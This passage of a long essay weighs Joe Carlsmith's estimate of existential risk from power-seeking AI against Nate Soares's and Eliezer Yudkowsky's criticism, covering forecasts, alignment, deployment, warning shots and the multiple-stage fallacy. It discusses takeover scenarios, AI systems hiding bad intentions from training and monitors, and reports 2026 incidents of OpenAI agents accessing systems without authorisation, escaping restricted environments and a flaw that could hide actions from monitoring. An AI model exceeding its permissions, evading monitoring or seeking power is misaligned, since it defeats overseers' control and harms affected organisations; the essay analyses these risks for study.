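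The forecasters with the two largest jumps may have been correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy, but they may also have been thinking of catastrophes outside the six premises or have misread a conditional question. The 13 who stayed with the product of their six probabilities don't show that the method is sound, because they had already done the multiplication.

Good Judgment also asked questions that skip most of the premises. In the final round, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070. If it did arrive by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent, against 1 percent from the six-premise version. Part of the difference must come from the later deadline, which allows another 130 years for such a catastrophe to happen. AGI also differs from APS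 systems, though Carlsmith wondered whether the two were different enough to justify 40 percent for AGI and 80 percent for APS systems. Even if splitting the question explained the whole difference, the superforecasters' more direct answer would still be about half of Carlsmith's 5 percent.

Carlsmith moved somewhat toward the superforecasters but didn't defer to them. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and their record is less proven on questions this far ahead. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. The superforecasters gave 40 percent to the last premise, that losing power to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. He was least inclined to defer on this one because it seemed to him largely a question of ethics. But he recognised that he would have become more confident in his own view if their numbers had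 been higher, so he had to become at least a little less confident because they were lower.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 without Carlsmith's premises. The institute recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. During the project, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But the sceptics' median was well below Carlsmith's 5 percent even though nobody had asked them to multiply his six premises.

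## What Soares and Carlsmith disagree about in the premises

Soares spent most of *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on AI itself and discussed multiplying the probabilities only near the end. He thought the difference between Carlsmith's 5 percent and his own 77 percent was "stark enough to imply significant object-level disagreement", so he went through Carlsmith's three-premise version and explained his own numbers. Carlsmith replied point by point.

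### What a dangerous AI system could do

Much of Soares's thinking is about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else big enough to take over the world. He believes an AI system could get one mainly by thinking well. His example is tiny machines that spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Living cells already build proteins to order, so he thinks the hard part of making such machines is understanding how proteins fold. A system with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do the laboratory work.

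Soares also expects this kind of ability to arrive abruptly, because 90 percent of a working design doesn't give you 90 percent of the effect. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith found that example fairly convincing, but he pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to become capable of crossing the Atlantic. A commenter noted that a six-year-old could grow up and learn software engineering in about 200,000 of those million hours, leaving 800,000 hours of skilled work. The commenter found such slow improvement plausible but suspected that Soares did not.

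Carlsmith finds it harder to describe how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. His report lists many things that could hold an AI system back. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, some science needs laboratories and slow physical experiments, and a system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with AI of their own. He told Soares he expected assumptions about take-off speed and the difficulty of getting a decisive advantage to be an important source of disagreement. More than half of the gap between their totals does come from what happens after people deploy misaligned systems.

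The same picture helps explain why Soares gives premise 2, about incentives, 100 percent. He argues that anything able to design a working nanomachine must concentrate on the few details that matter to the result. He counts that as planning, so he concludes that people who want very capable AI will get planners. Carlsmith was sympathetic but not certain. He noted that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without otherwise preparing for it, and that a program that plays the video game StarCraft can carry out clever strategies that would be useless anywhere else. If systems this rigid could do most of the valuable work, people would have less reason to build APS systems. Soares agreed that a rigid system able to build world-saving technology would be the best hope anyone knew of, but he didn't expect it to be feasible.

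### When advanced AI will arrive

For premise 1, Carlsmith relied mostly on other people's forecasts. A model by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, compares AI systems with the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65 percent. In April 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first AGI in 2038. Experts surveyed in 2017 put the probability of full automation of work by 2066 at anywhere from 3 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on how the question described it. Carlsmith settled on 65 percent and thought that anything below 10 percent would be "weirdly confident".

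Soares's 85 percent comes more from his own impression of the field. He thought AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Around 2006 people said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and by 2021 computers could do all three. Sceptics no longer seemed able to name anything definite that had to happen before AGI. Soares had read about the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi, and concluded that the world looks much like this when an invention is close, though he admitted that it can look similar when the invention is still a little way off.

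Carlsmith gave less weight than Soares to the lack of known obstacles. He argued that engineers can list the obstacles to a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics, whereas people are "groping around" with AI and might not recognise an obstacle. He also warned against judging by how far a field has come, because he found it plausible that more than 50 years of impressive neuroscience had brought researchers less than halfway to emulating a human brain.

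Soares and Carlsmith could do little to change each other's minds about when AGI might arrive, and Soares summed up his attitude as "wanna bet?". But their views weren't very far apart, as Carlsmith was sympathetic to the view that AGI within five years wouldn't be very shocking, though two years would be a stretch.

### How hard alignment has to be

Carlsmith is more worried about alignment than his 40 percent for premise 3 suggests. He expects it to be very difficult to build a powerful system that would not seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible conditions. He hopes instead for a system that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, because developers limit its abilities, monitor it and give it reasons to cooperate. Companies already manage self-interested contractors this way, by paying them for their work and keeping them away from the company bank account.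 But as Carlsmith says, this depends on the contractors not being too good at hacking.

Soares's argument requires only that alignment be too hard to solve between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. He doesn't expect it to be the hardest technical problem people have faced. He compares hoping that it will be easy enough to hoping that your code won't have bugs. He also says that humans invented condoms even though natural selection shaped them very strongly for reproduction.

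Carlsmith didn't think the evolution example showed much about developers who are intelligently trying to avoid the problem. He gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". He also expected years of work with systems advanced enough to teach people about the real problem, with weaker AI helping more and more, rather than a short, decisive interval. Developers would try a system in limited settings, see what went wrong and take back some of its influence. Each extension of its reach might be the fatal one, but the chance of that depends on what people have learned by then. He thought imagining one "big red deploy button" made the risk at that moment look too large.

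How much people can learn from weaker AI systems depends on whether stronger ones fail in the same ways. A footnote in the report describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it ran. When he varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to perform the relevant tasks only some of the time, so some still slipped through. Organisms survived by appearing slow, and Soares fears that training an AI system until it stops showing signs of bad intentions would likewise reward it for hiding them. But Ofria did notice both tricks, and Carlsmith is counting on people to notice such problems while the systems are still weak.

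Readers of the exchange disagreed about how much of the gap this explains. One thought that disagreement about AI risk in general came mainly from inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers trained it toward. This reader saw worrying signs but no "slam dunk argument" that powerful systems would usually fail. Another replied that optimism about global coordination and about specifying the right goal mattered much more, and that the optimists were badly wrong about both.

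### Who would deploy a dangerous system

Soares expects the final period before powerful AI to be a mess, more like *Catch-22*, where everybody fumbles, than *Saving Private Ryan*, where people competently do their duty. He imagines developers finding that their system is drawing up plans to kill everyone, then retraining it until they can no longer see the plans. A few people with little influence in the organisation warn that this hides the problem instead of fixing it. He thinks the people in charge will feel cornered and convince themselves that things look fine.

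Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who saw an explicit plan for human extinction would react much more strongly than that. He was less sure about subtler signs, and he found it "pretty imaginable" that developers would run a dangerous system on computers connected to the internet. He also expected long delays before people gave AI systems important jobs, as with electricity and self-driving cars. Bureaucracy, regulation and ordinary fear of new technology would be enough to cause these delays, even if nobody was wise about AI risk. Some kinds of incompetence therefore help, because the public may overreact to a small accident in a way that also prevents a larger one.

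But a thought experiment in his report supports Soares. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. The scientists keep them in a laboratory until a pandemic starts, or a rival country gains in power, and somebody decides that the chimpanzees are too useful to leave there. Carlsmith thinks people might make the same choice about AI systems even if they strongly suspected that the systems would seek power in some realistic situations. So he and Soares agree that people will be tempted to use such systems, but disagree about how many will resist and for how long.

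### Whether people learn from warning shots

Soares doubts that humanity will ever get a trillion-dollar warning. If AI abilities rise quickly, developers might go in a weekend from systems too weak to do that much damage to systems able to kill everyone. He also doubts that a warning would help. COVID-19 was, by his estimate, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he didn't expect governments to respond by ending gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only "a mere handful of academics" defended that research, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it.

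Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling, but countered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island contributed to large cuts in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, cuts he suspects did more harm than good. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans stop it by shutting down the internet. He could easily picture research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that this disaster might be enough to provoke such a response, but thought it very unlikely that an AI system would be powerful enough to cause that much damage and no more.

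The size of the damage doesn't seem to determine how people react to a disaster. Carlsmith puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $770 billion and the cost of COVID-19 in the United States alone at about $16 trillion. If Soares and Carlsmith are right about their examples, the much cheaper disaster did more to restrict the technology involved. Nuclear power also had large commercial interests behind it, so business support doesn't guarantee that an industry will escape restrictions. On the other hand, Carlsmith acknowledges that countries still haven't solved climate change, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

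These examples don't support 95 percent for premise 5, since people have sometimes reacted strongly to technological disasters. Soares's better argument is that no survivable disaster of the right size will happen, which depends almost entirely on his view of how quickly AI will become dangerous.

### Moderate hopes about many things

Soares guessed that Carlsmith was approaching the subject from an angle that Soares found foreign. Carlsmith gave a simpler explanation. He put more weight than Soares on optimistic values for many variables: how easy alignment is, when AI arrives, how fast it improves, whether APS systems matter much, how hard it is to gain a decisive advantage, how competent civilisation is, and whether people can correct failures. He also thought "some crucial aspect of this discourse" might be confused. He therefore had real doubts about many premises that Soares considered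 more than 90 percent likely, "and this adds up".

Disagreement about these eight variables can account for the whole gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Suppose good news about any one of them would prevent a catastrophe before 2070, and they are independent. If each has a 30 percent chance of turning out well, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent (0.7⁸). If each has a 3 percent chance, it is about 78 percent (0.97⁸). But the first assumption favors Carlsmith too much, because good news about one variable often isn't enough. For example, his own report says that serious risks can arise without a fast take-off.

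A critic will see moderate probabilities on every premise as the habit that the charge describes. Carlsmith does give specific reasons about the world for most of his hopes, such as the years of experience with weaker systems and the public reaction to nuclear accidents, though someone could reject them. His doubt about the discourse as a whole is more suspicious, because it affects all the premises at once. He should apply the full discount for that doubt only once, and a much smaller one to the later premises, given that the early ones have come true.

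If Carlsmith took a tenth off each of the first five premises for this general doubt, when he should have taken it off only once, his total should have been about 8 percent instead of 5. He can't have taken more than a fifth off each, because his starting probability for premise 2 would then have been above 100 percent, and even a fifth would raise the corrected total only to about 12.5 percent.

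Soares's probabilities need explaining as well. The reader who had looked for a slam-dunk argument pointed out that both men seemed content to leave open the hard question of how difficult inner alignment is. If that question is unresolved, the reader argued, nobody should be very confident of disaster. Another reader answered that this applies only to disasters that depend on inner misalignment. Soares could still rely on his low opinion of civilisation's competence, which supports high probabilities for alignment, deployment and correction all at once. Anyone who shares that opinion can reach his conclusion without thinking alignment especially hard. Without it, there is little reason to put all three probabilities above 90 percent.

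Carlsmith suggested turning his disagreement with Soares about competence into specific predictions, such as what people would do if they saw an AI system trying to kill someone. Nobody has run that test, but in 2026 people saw what happens when AI systems break into places they were told to stay out of or were never told to enter.

### What the events of 2026 add

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's AI agents got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation, and OpenAI halted development for a time. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes a second halt in September, just after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for a Department of Education site, and in another they took public information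 from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model also used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that they found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. The agents had been told to attack, so their escapes are evidence of ability and not of bad objectives. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system includes hacking among its abilities, so this favours Soares on premise 1. The escapes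 don't establish that the agents were better than the best human hackers, or that they understood what gaining power over people would do for them.

The year's events also support Soares on premise 2. Carlsmith had suggested that the dangers of planning systems might lead companies to prefer other kinds. OpenAI instead repaired its software, restricted internet access and resumed training its most advanced models 11 days after the pause began. That suggests a very strong incentive to build capable agents, though less agentic systems might have been able to do the same work. Even if the first two premises had clearly come true, Soares's credibility relative to Carlsmith's would rise by a factor of only 1.6 (85 percent divided by 52 percent).

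Carlsmith's view of warning shots looks better supported than Soares's. Carlsmith predicted in his report that weaker systems would misbehave first, and he listed attempts to break out of contained environments and to get unauthorised access to resources among the signs that should "get us very worried". Both happened in 2026, and humanity survived and could study them. Soares had written that people would be lucky if their first AI failure was only a warning, but he could fairly reply that he meant failures of much more powerful systems.

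Neither Soares nor Carlsmith gets much support on alignment itself. OpenAI's repairs limit what its agents can do and make them easier to watch. Carlsmith counts such measures toward a system's good behaviour in practice, so they support his lower number for premise 3 if they hold up. But his report also warns about "band-aids" that correct what a system does without changing its objectives. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

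The public response partly supports both Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith expected alarm, and by the end of September OpenAI had stopped training twice, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and legislators were pressing for one. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several AI companies. Soares expected people to carry on regardless, and President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

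On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed on 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and a target of 31 January 2027 for the first committee review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

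The accord is a weak version of the changed safety standards that Carlsmith thought AI failures could bring about. Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers, which is at least a start on international cooperation. Soares can still argue that a civilisation that responds with a one-page promise is wasting the warning. But this was a lot of activity for incidents that did so little harm, as Carlsmith can point out, since the two government agencies reported no access to nonpublic information in one case and no effect on websites or databases in the other.

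The events of 2026 hardly test premises 4 and 5, where Soares and Carlsmith differ most about what follows a failure, because none of them caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage. We can't tell from them whether AI systems will pass quickly from costly failures to fatal ones. They are also weak evidence of how governments would behave after a disaster a thousand times worse, since governments might pass laws out of fear that they didn't pass out of embarrassment.

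If 2027 passed without warning shots, that wouldn't settle much either. In his report, Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, whether or not anyone has fixed the systems' objectives. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

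## Yudkowsky's 2025 version of the charge and the revised estimate

In a note added to his report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from 5 percent to above 10 percent. His critics kept citing the older number, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky used it as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

The revision supports the charge if Carlsmith made it because he found that he hadn't taken the early premises as given when he judged the later ones, or that making six separate estimates had misled him. If he instead decided that alignment was harder than he had thought, or governments slower, then he had been wrong about AI, and any method would have given him too low a number.

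### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

The note says Carlsmith's probability estimates have shifted, but it gives only the new total. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of the report, lists the old figures for the premises and adds that he no longer fully endorses them.

Faster AI progress can't fully explain the revised estimate. If Carlsmith had become certain that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070 and left his other five numbers alone, his total would have been just under 8 percent. With premise 1 still at 65 percent, he could have reached 10 percent by raising premise 5 from 40 to about 78 percent, or by raising premises 3 and 5 to about 56 percent each. Stronger correlations between the premises could also have raised the total enough, as in the earlier example of a badly run world, which reached 11 percent with each premise's overall probability unchanged.

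In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says he realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5 percent was too low. He had given APS systems a 65 percent chance of arriving, so his estimate implied about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if they did arrive (5 divided by 65). When he imagined facing a machine that outdoes people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, he expected to be very scared, and "more than 8% scared".

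That is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that people change their minds less when they imagine an event than when they see it. Carlsmith describes the problem as imagining the future without a gut reaction to it. His example is GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you are 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of doom at 50 percent if you saw such a model and at 10 percent otherwise. The table shows three estimates of the chance of doom you might give in advance.

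| How you answer | Doom if GPT-6 is scary smart | Doom if it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, without splitting the question | | | 10% |
| Splitting it, but with little feeling for the first case | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Splitting it, with the number you would give on seeing the model | 50% | 10% | 42% |

Someone who gives the middle answer can, in principle, lose money on it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. She would agree in advance to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because she expects it to be worth $20 by then. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, she will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

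In this example, splitting the question moves her estimate from 10 to 18 percent, closer to the right answer. The remaining error comes from the 20 percent, a conditional probability she wrote down without properly imagining the condition. Splitting the question also let Carlsmith find his own mistake, because he could divide his total by the probability he had assigned to his first premise.

His check gives the critics some support, since it treats the last five premises as a single question and his answer was higher than the product of his five numbers, as the charge predicts. But he had already merged some of those premises in 2021. His three-premise version implied a 7 percent chance of catastrophe given APS systems (0.35 × 0.20), and he was content with it, so reducing the number of stages had not been enough to alarm him.

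A reader raised a similar objection in the 2021 thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The reader pointed out that 5 percent meant being about 95 percent confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith's later check is more demanding, because the 95 percent includes the 35 percent of cases where nobody can build APS systems by then. In those cases, even a pessimist would expect humanity to be reasonably safe from them.

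The weak point in Carlsmith's reasoning is that it relies on how he expected to feel. He raises this himself with the example of someone afraid of flying, who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane but shouldn't raise her estimate now. He chose to trust his future self because he will have seen more by then, and because he thinks words like "superintelligence" are hard to take in from a distance. He calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could accept his description of his feelings and still think that 8 percent was the better number.

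He also suspects that his 5 percent contained a general hope that the arguments for doom would turn out to be confused and that this would become clearer with time. He isn't sure that, if asked in 2021, he would have said he expected to grow less worried over the years. If that hope led him to lower the probability of every premise, removing those reductions could have raised his total to as much as 12.5 percent, as calculated earlier, which would account for the whole revision. But he never says that he applied the hope to each premise separately.

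### Bad news or a mistake

Carlsmith asks whether he might simply have received bad news between 2021 and 2022. Probability theory limits how often that should happen. If a forecaster thinks there is a chance *q* that she will one day put a risk at 10 percent or more, she should already put it at *q* × 10 percent or more. If she puts it at 5 percent, *q* can be at most one half. So Carlsmith should have given his estimate at most an even chance of ever doubling, and it more than doubled within about a year. He writes that he may have seen enough worrying evidence to justify the increase, but that alternatively "I was just wrong".

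An estimate can rise without having been wrong. The essay includes an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace in which you are in a boat on a river. You are 80 percent sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and you think any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is therefore 8 percent. A mile before the waterfall, you will pass a sign if the river is safe. You expect to see no sign, and when you don't, your risk rises to 10 percent, as you predicted.

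Carlsmith's 2021 numbers had the same structure. He gave his first two premises a 52 percent chance of both coming true. If they did, his other four numbers implied a 9.9 percent chance of catastrophe, and if they didn't, the risk would fall close to zero. He should therefore have expected his estimate to almost double if both premises came true. But it passed 10 percent by May 2022, before either premise had clearly come true. The essay also says that the latest language models should not have surprised him very much given his explicit beliefs, although he felt surprised at a gut level. A mistake in the original numbers is therefore a more likely explanation for the increase than bad news.

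Carlsmith's own account gives the charge some support. He wrote his probabilities as conditional on APS systems but did not fully imagine a world with those systems when he estimated them. Correcting this raised his estimate from 5 percent to at least 10 percent. An increase to 10 percent closes about a quarter of the gap to Soares's 77 percent on a logarithmic scale, or 5 of the 72 percentage points.

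### Carlsmith's view in 2025

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to join the AI company Anthropic. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works there on the constitution for its Claude models, a document about how they should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future.

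Carlsmith's double-digit estimate could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, and it has no 2070 deadline or list of premises. Someone who kept his other 2021 numbers but now considered the first two premises settled would get 9.9 percent, which rounds to 10. The estimate therefore can't show whether he has changed his numbers again since 2022.

He does say that he has become more pessimistic, because of what he found when he spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could for aligning superintelligent AI systems. The plan depends on either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Luck would mean that people can control superintelligent systems without first making rapid scientific progress, and he doesn't think anyone can count on that. Otherwise people would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make that progress. They would have little experience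 with these systems and would find it increasingly hard to check their work, and some of the systems might be secretly undermining the research. Researchers also couldn't learn by trial and error from the most dangerous failures, and would be working under commercial and geopolitical pressure.

In 2021 Carlsmith's reasons for hope included help from weaker AI and the years of experience people would get from working with it. He now has less confidence in both, which should raise his probabilities for premises 3 and 5. Soares could fairly say that Carlsmith has moved toward him on alignment. But this part of the change concerns the premises, and it would have raised a direct guess at the overall risk just as much as a product of six probabilities.

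At least one of Carlsmith's second thoughts points toward less danger rather than more. A LessWrong commenter complained that the 2021 report doesn't discuss how a misaligned AI system would weigh the costs and benefits of attempting a takeover, or how likely it would be to decide against one. Carlsmith has called the report "somewhat guilty" of this. A system that expects to fail, or that can get most of what it wants peacefully, may never try. Accounting for this would lower the probability of premise 4, or at least give a reason not to raise it.

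### The example Yudkowsky chose

The August 2025 dispute began in the comments on a LessWrong post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. He argued that working as a "moderate" is good for a person's thinking, because you have to know the technical details to persuade a company's staff. By moderates he meant people who try to persuade AI companies to make limited safety improvements, while radicals want much larger changes.

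Yudkowsky replied by asking how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. His first example was Cotra's comparison of AI systems with the brain, which had put the median date for AGI around 2050. His second was Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, which he called an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He said it gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

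A commenter quickly pointed out that the last part was wrong. Carlsmith's 80 percent was the probability that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems, assuming that people could build them. Somebody might try to build one without strong incentives, and APS systems are a much narrower category than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction and explained that he had been posting from his phone.

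The same commenter still agreed that the report commits the multiple-stage fallacy, and had thought so when it came out, because in their view AI systems could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. But the commenter put the premise that these incentives will exist at about 90 percent, and after some discussion perhaps 95.

If strong incentives are 90 percent likely, and takeover is no more likely without them than with them, leaving out the cases without them lowers the estimate by at most a tenth, or a fifth at Carlsmith's 80 percent. This omission can't turn a high estimate into a low one, though the commenter may well have had other faults in mind.

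Another participant thought 90 percent was far too low for a claim that had already come true, and offered to bet on it. This participant suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year on building such systems would be a reasonable test, and said it was hard to think of a definition that companies didn't already meet. The commenter replied that "strong incentives" meant much more than $1 billion, and referred to incentives when APS systems become feasible. By then, the commenter argued, some other design might work better. For instance, a system could be extremely useful without any accurate model of how to gain power over people. Or the incentives might become strong only after other kinds of AI had already automated the economy. The commenter agreed, however, that people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system right away.

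Two people who both rejected Carlsmith's estimate, and largely agreed about what companies were doing, disagreed about whether his second premise deserved 90 percent or near certainty. Carlsmith's wording is part of the problem. The bettor searched the report briefly and found little indication of what counts as a strong incentive. Vague premises are a weakness of this kind of estimate, but they can raise the result as easily as lower it.

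Yudkowsky also picked an odd premise to attack. Even on his mistaken reading, raising its probability from 80 to 100 percent would have increased the total by only about one percentage point. The 40 percent estimates for alignment and permanent disempowerment lowered the total far more, and he didn't mention them.

### Whether people select for moderate conclusions

Yudkowsky's comment also offered a new explanation. He argued that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", and that sounding nice doesn't make a belief true. He thought forecasts like AGI in 2050 and a 5 percent risk sounded reasonable in the circles around Open Philanthropy, and that people who followed the evidence to other conclusions came to look like extremists. He added that some people hold extreme views for bad reasons, and criticised a fellow pessimist for claiming 99.9999 percent certainty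 of doom.

An earlier version of this idea appears in the 2021 thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where a commenter objected to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours giving 1 to 10 percent as the range of estimates of AI risk. The commenter argued that the range should be wider if AI is hard to forecast, and that "uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism". The commenter also cited "obvious social reasons" for how people talk about the danger.

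This claim about motive is hard to reconcile with the claim about arithmetic. The multiple-stage fallacy is supposed to mislead honest forecasters who have no preferred answer. If Carlsmith had favored a moderate-sounding number, he could have reached it with six premises, three or none, so giving up multiplication wouldn't have helped him.

The two explanations also predict different results. If the number of stages had lowered his estimate, his three-premise version should have given a higher figure than his six-premise version, but it didn't. A preference for an answer near 5 percent would make the two versions agree. Their agreement is therefore evidence against the claim about stages but not against the claim about selection, although his stated wish to keep his numbers consistent would also explain it.

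Some of Carlsmith's later writing gives the selection claim a little support. In the 2023 essay he suspects that the main obstacles to changing one's mind quickly enough about AI are social, such as embarrassment, status and loyalty to a group. But he says his own low number came from part of him still expecting the world to go on as normal and being unable to picture the alternative, which can happen without any social pressure. Few people are good at noticing when they believe something because their friends would approve, though, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

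Carlsmith faced social pressure in more than one direction. In 2021 he worried that his friends and colleagues were too heavily selected for concern about AI, which would have pushed his estimate up. To most people outside those circles, a 5 percent chance of losing control of the world to AI doesn't sound moderate. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of his report, with estimates as high as Kokotajlo's 65 percent. In 2025, when he was about to join one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, Carlsmith wrote that none of them had an adequate plan for doing so safely. This suggests that his views by then weren't shaped only by a wish to sound agreeable to his new colleagues.

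Participants in the LessWrong thread disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy had influenced other people's beliefs. One thought that its power over grants, and its habit of not explaining them, had made people careful about what they said. Another had seen nothing like this with AGI forecasts in 2022. Shlegeris said his argument didn't apply to that period anyway, because in 2020 hardly anyone was pressing AI companies for specific safety changes. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky considered Carlsmith's report unrepresentative and warned against supporting a broad theory with a few anecdotes. Yudkowsky's original case for the fallacy had the same weakness, since it relied on the examples of Silver and Kaufman.

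Social selection can affect pessimists as well. One participant thought that Yudkowsky's confident tone mainly reassured people who already leaned toward doom and put off others. If agreeable company can keep someone's estimate at 5 percent, admiration for a confident pessimist can keep it at 95, but neither possibility is evidence of which number is closer to the truth.

### Whether the error was obvious

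Most of the later argument was about hindsight. A participant who defended Yudkowsky distinguished between a prediction that is simply wrong and one that is wrong "in a way which seems blindingly obvious" once you think about it. The first may be bad luck, but the second suggests faulty reasoning. On this reading, Yudkowsky was pointing to a failure of reasoning, probably caused by a wish to sound moderate.

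A critic answered that "it was obvious" should not count as evidence once the result is known. The critic had thought about many of these questions before 2020 and found them confusing. Someone who made a clear prediction in advance and got it right deserves credit. Claiming afterwards that everyone should have seen it adds no information, because people would say the same about a hard question they happened to get right. The claim also encourages listeners to misremember how uncertain they were.

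The defender replied with an example from mathematics. Mathematicians accept a published proof. Years later, somebody finds a counterexample, which prompts them to reread the proof, and they see a mistake that anyone could have found on the day of publication by looking hard at the right line. It is then fair to call the mistake obvious in a sense, and to ask what habit caused everybody to miss it.

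A third participant thought that saying "obviously" can earn credit if you say it early enough. When one person predicts that a claim is false and another predicts that it is obviously false, the second person's way of thinking gains more credit if the claim proves false and should lose more if it proves true.

On that standard the pessimists have a partial answer to the critic. Soares accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy in 2021, and Yudkowsky had described the fallacy years before that, so neither waited for events. But nobody has a counterexample here, as the mathematicians in the example did. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, which is still more than four decades away, and events so far have mostly matched his expectations. If companies' rush to build AI agents confirms his second premise, then something he considered 80 percent likely came true. That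 favours a person who was certain of it over Carlsmith by a factor of only 1.25.

Without a counterexample, a low estimate alone doesn't show that the method behind it is flawed. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, observed that when a compact breakdown like Carlsmith's tends to give lower estimates, you can either blame the method or conclude something about the topic itself. He wasn't sure how conjunctive AI doom is, and he doubted the usual claim that it could come about in many ways. Someone already convinced that the risk is far above 5 percent will naturally blame the method, but anyone else needs to see the specific error in the reasoning.

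The best candidate for that line is the implied 92 percent chance of safety in a world with APS systems, which Carlsmith found himself. He didn't need a disaster to find it, and a reader could have calculated it in 2021. He later judged it too high, though Thorstad, Garfinkel and most of the superforecasters would think it too low.

The outcome by 2070 will be only limited evidence about who was right. If no catastrophe of this kind happens by then, that will favour Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent over Soares's 77 percent by about four to one (95 divided by 23). It won't show that Carlsmith reasoned well, since he could have made every mistake on Yudkowsky's list and still been lucky. A catastrophe would favour Soares by about fifteen to one, though it might leave no survivors.

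## The same charge against Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent. The number comes from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) built with present methods would kill everybody. Like Carlsmith, Adelstein split the argument into stages and multiplied their probabilities, although he knew about the multiple-stage fallacy.

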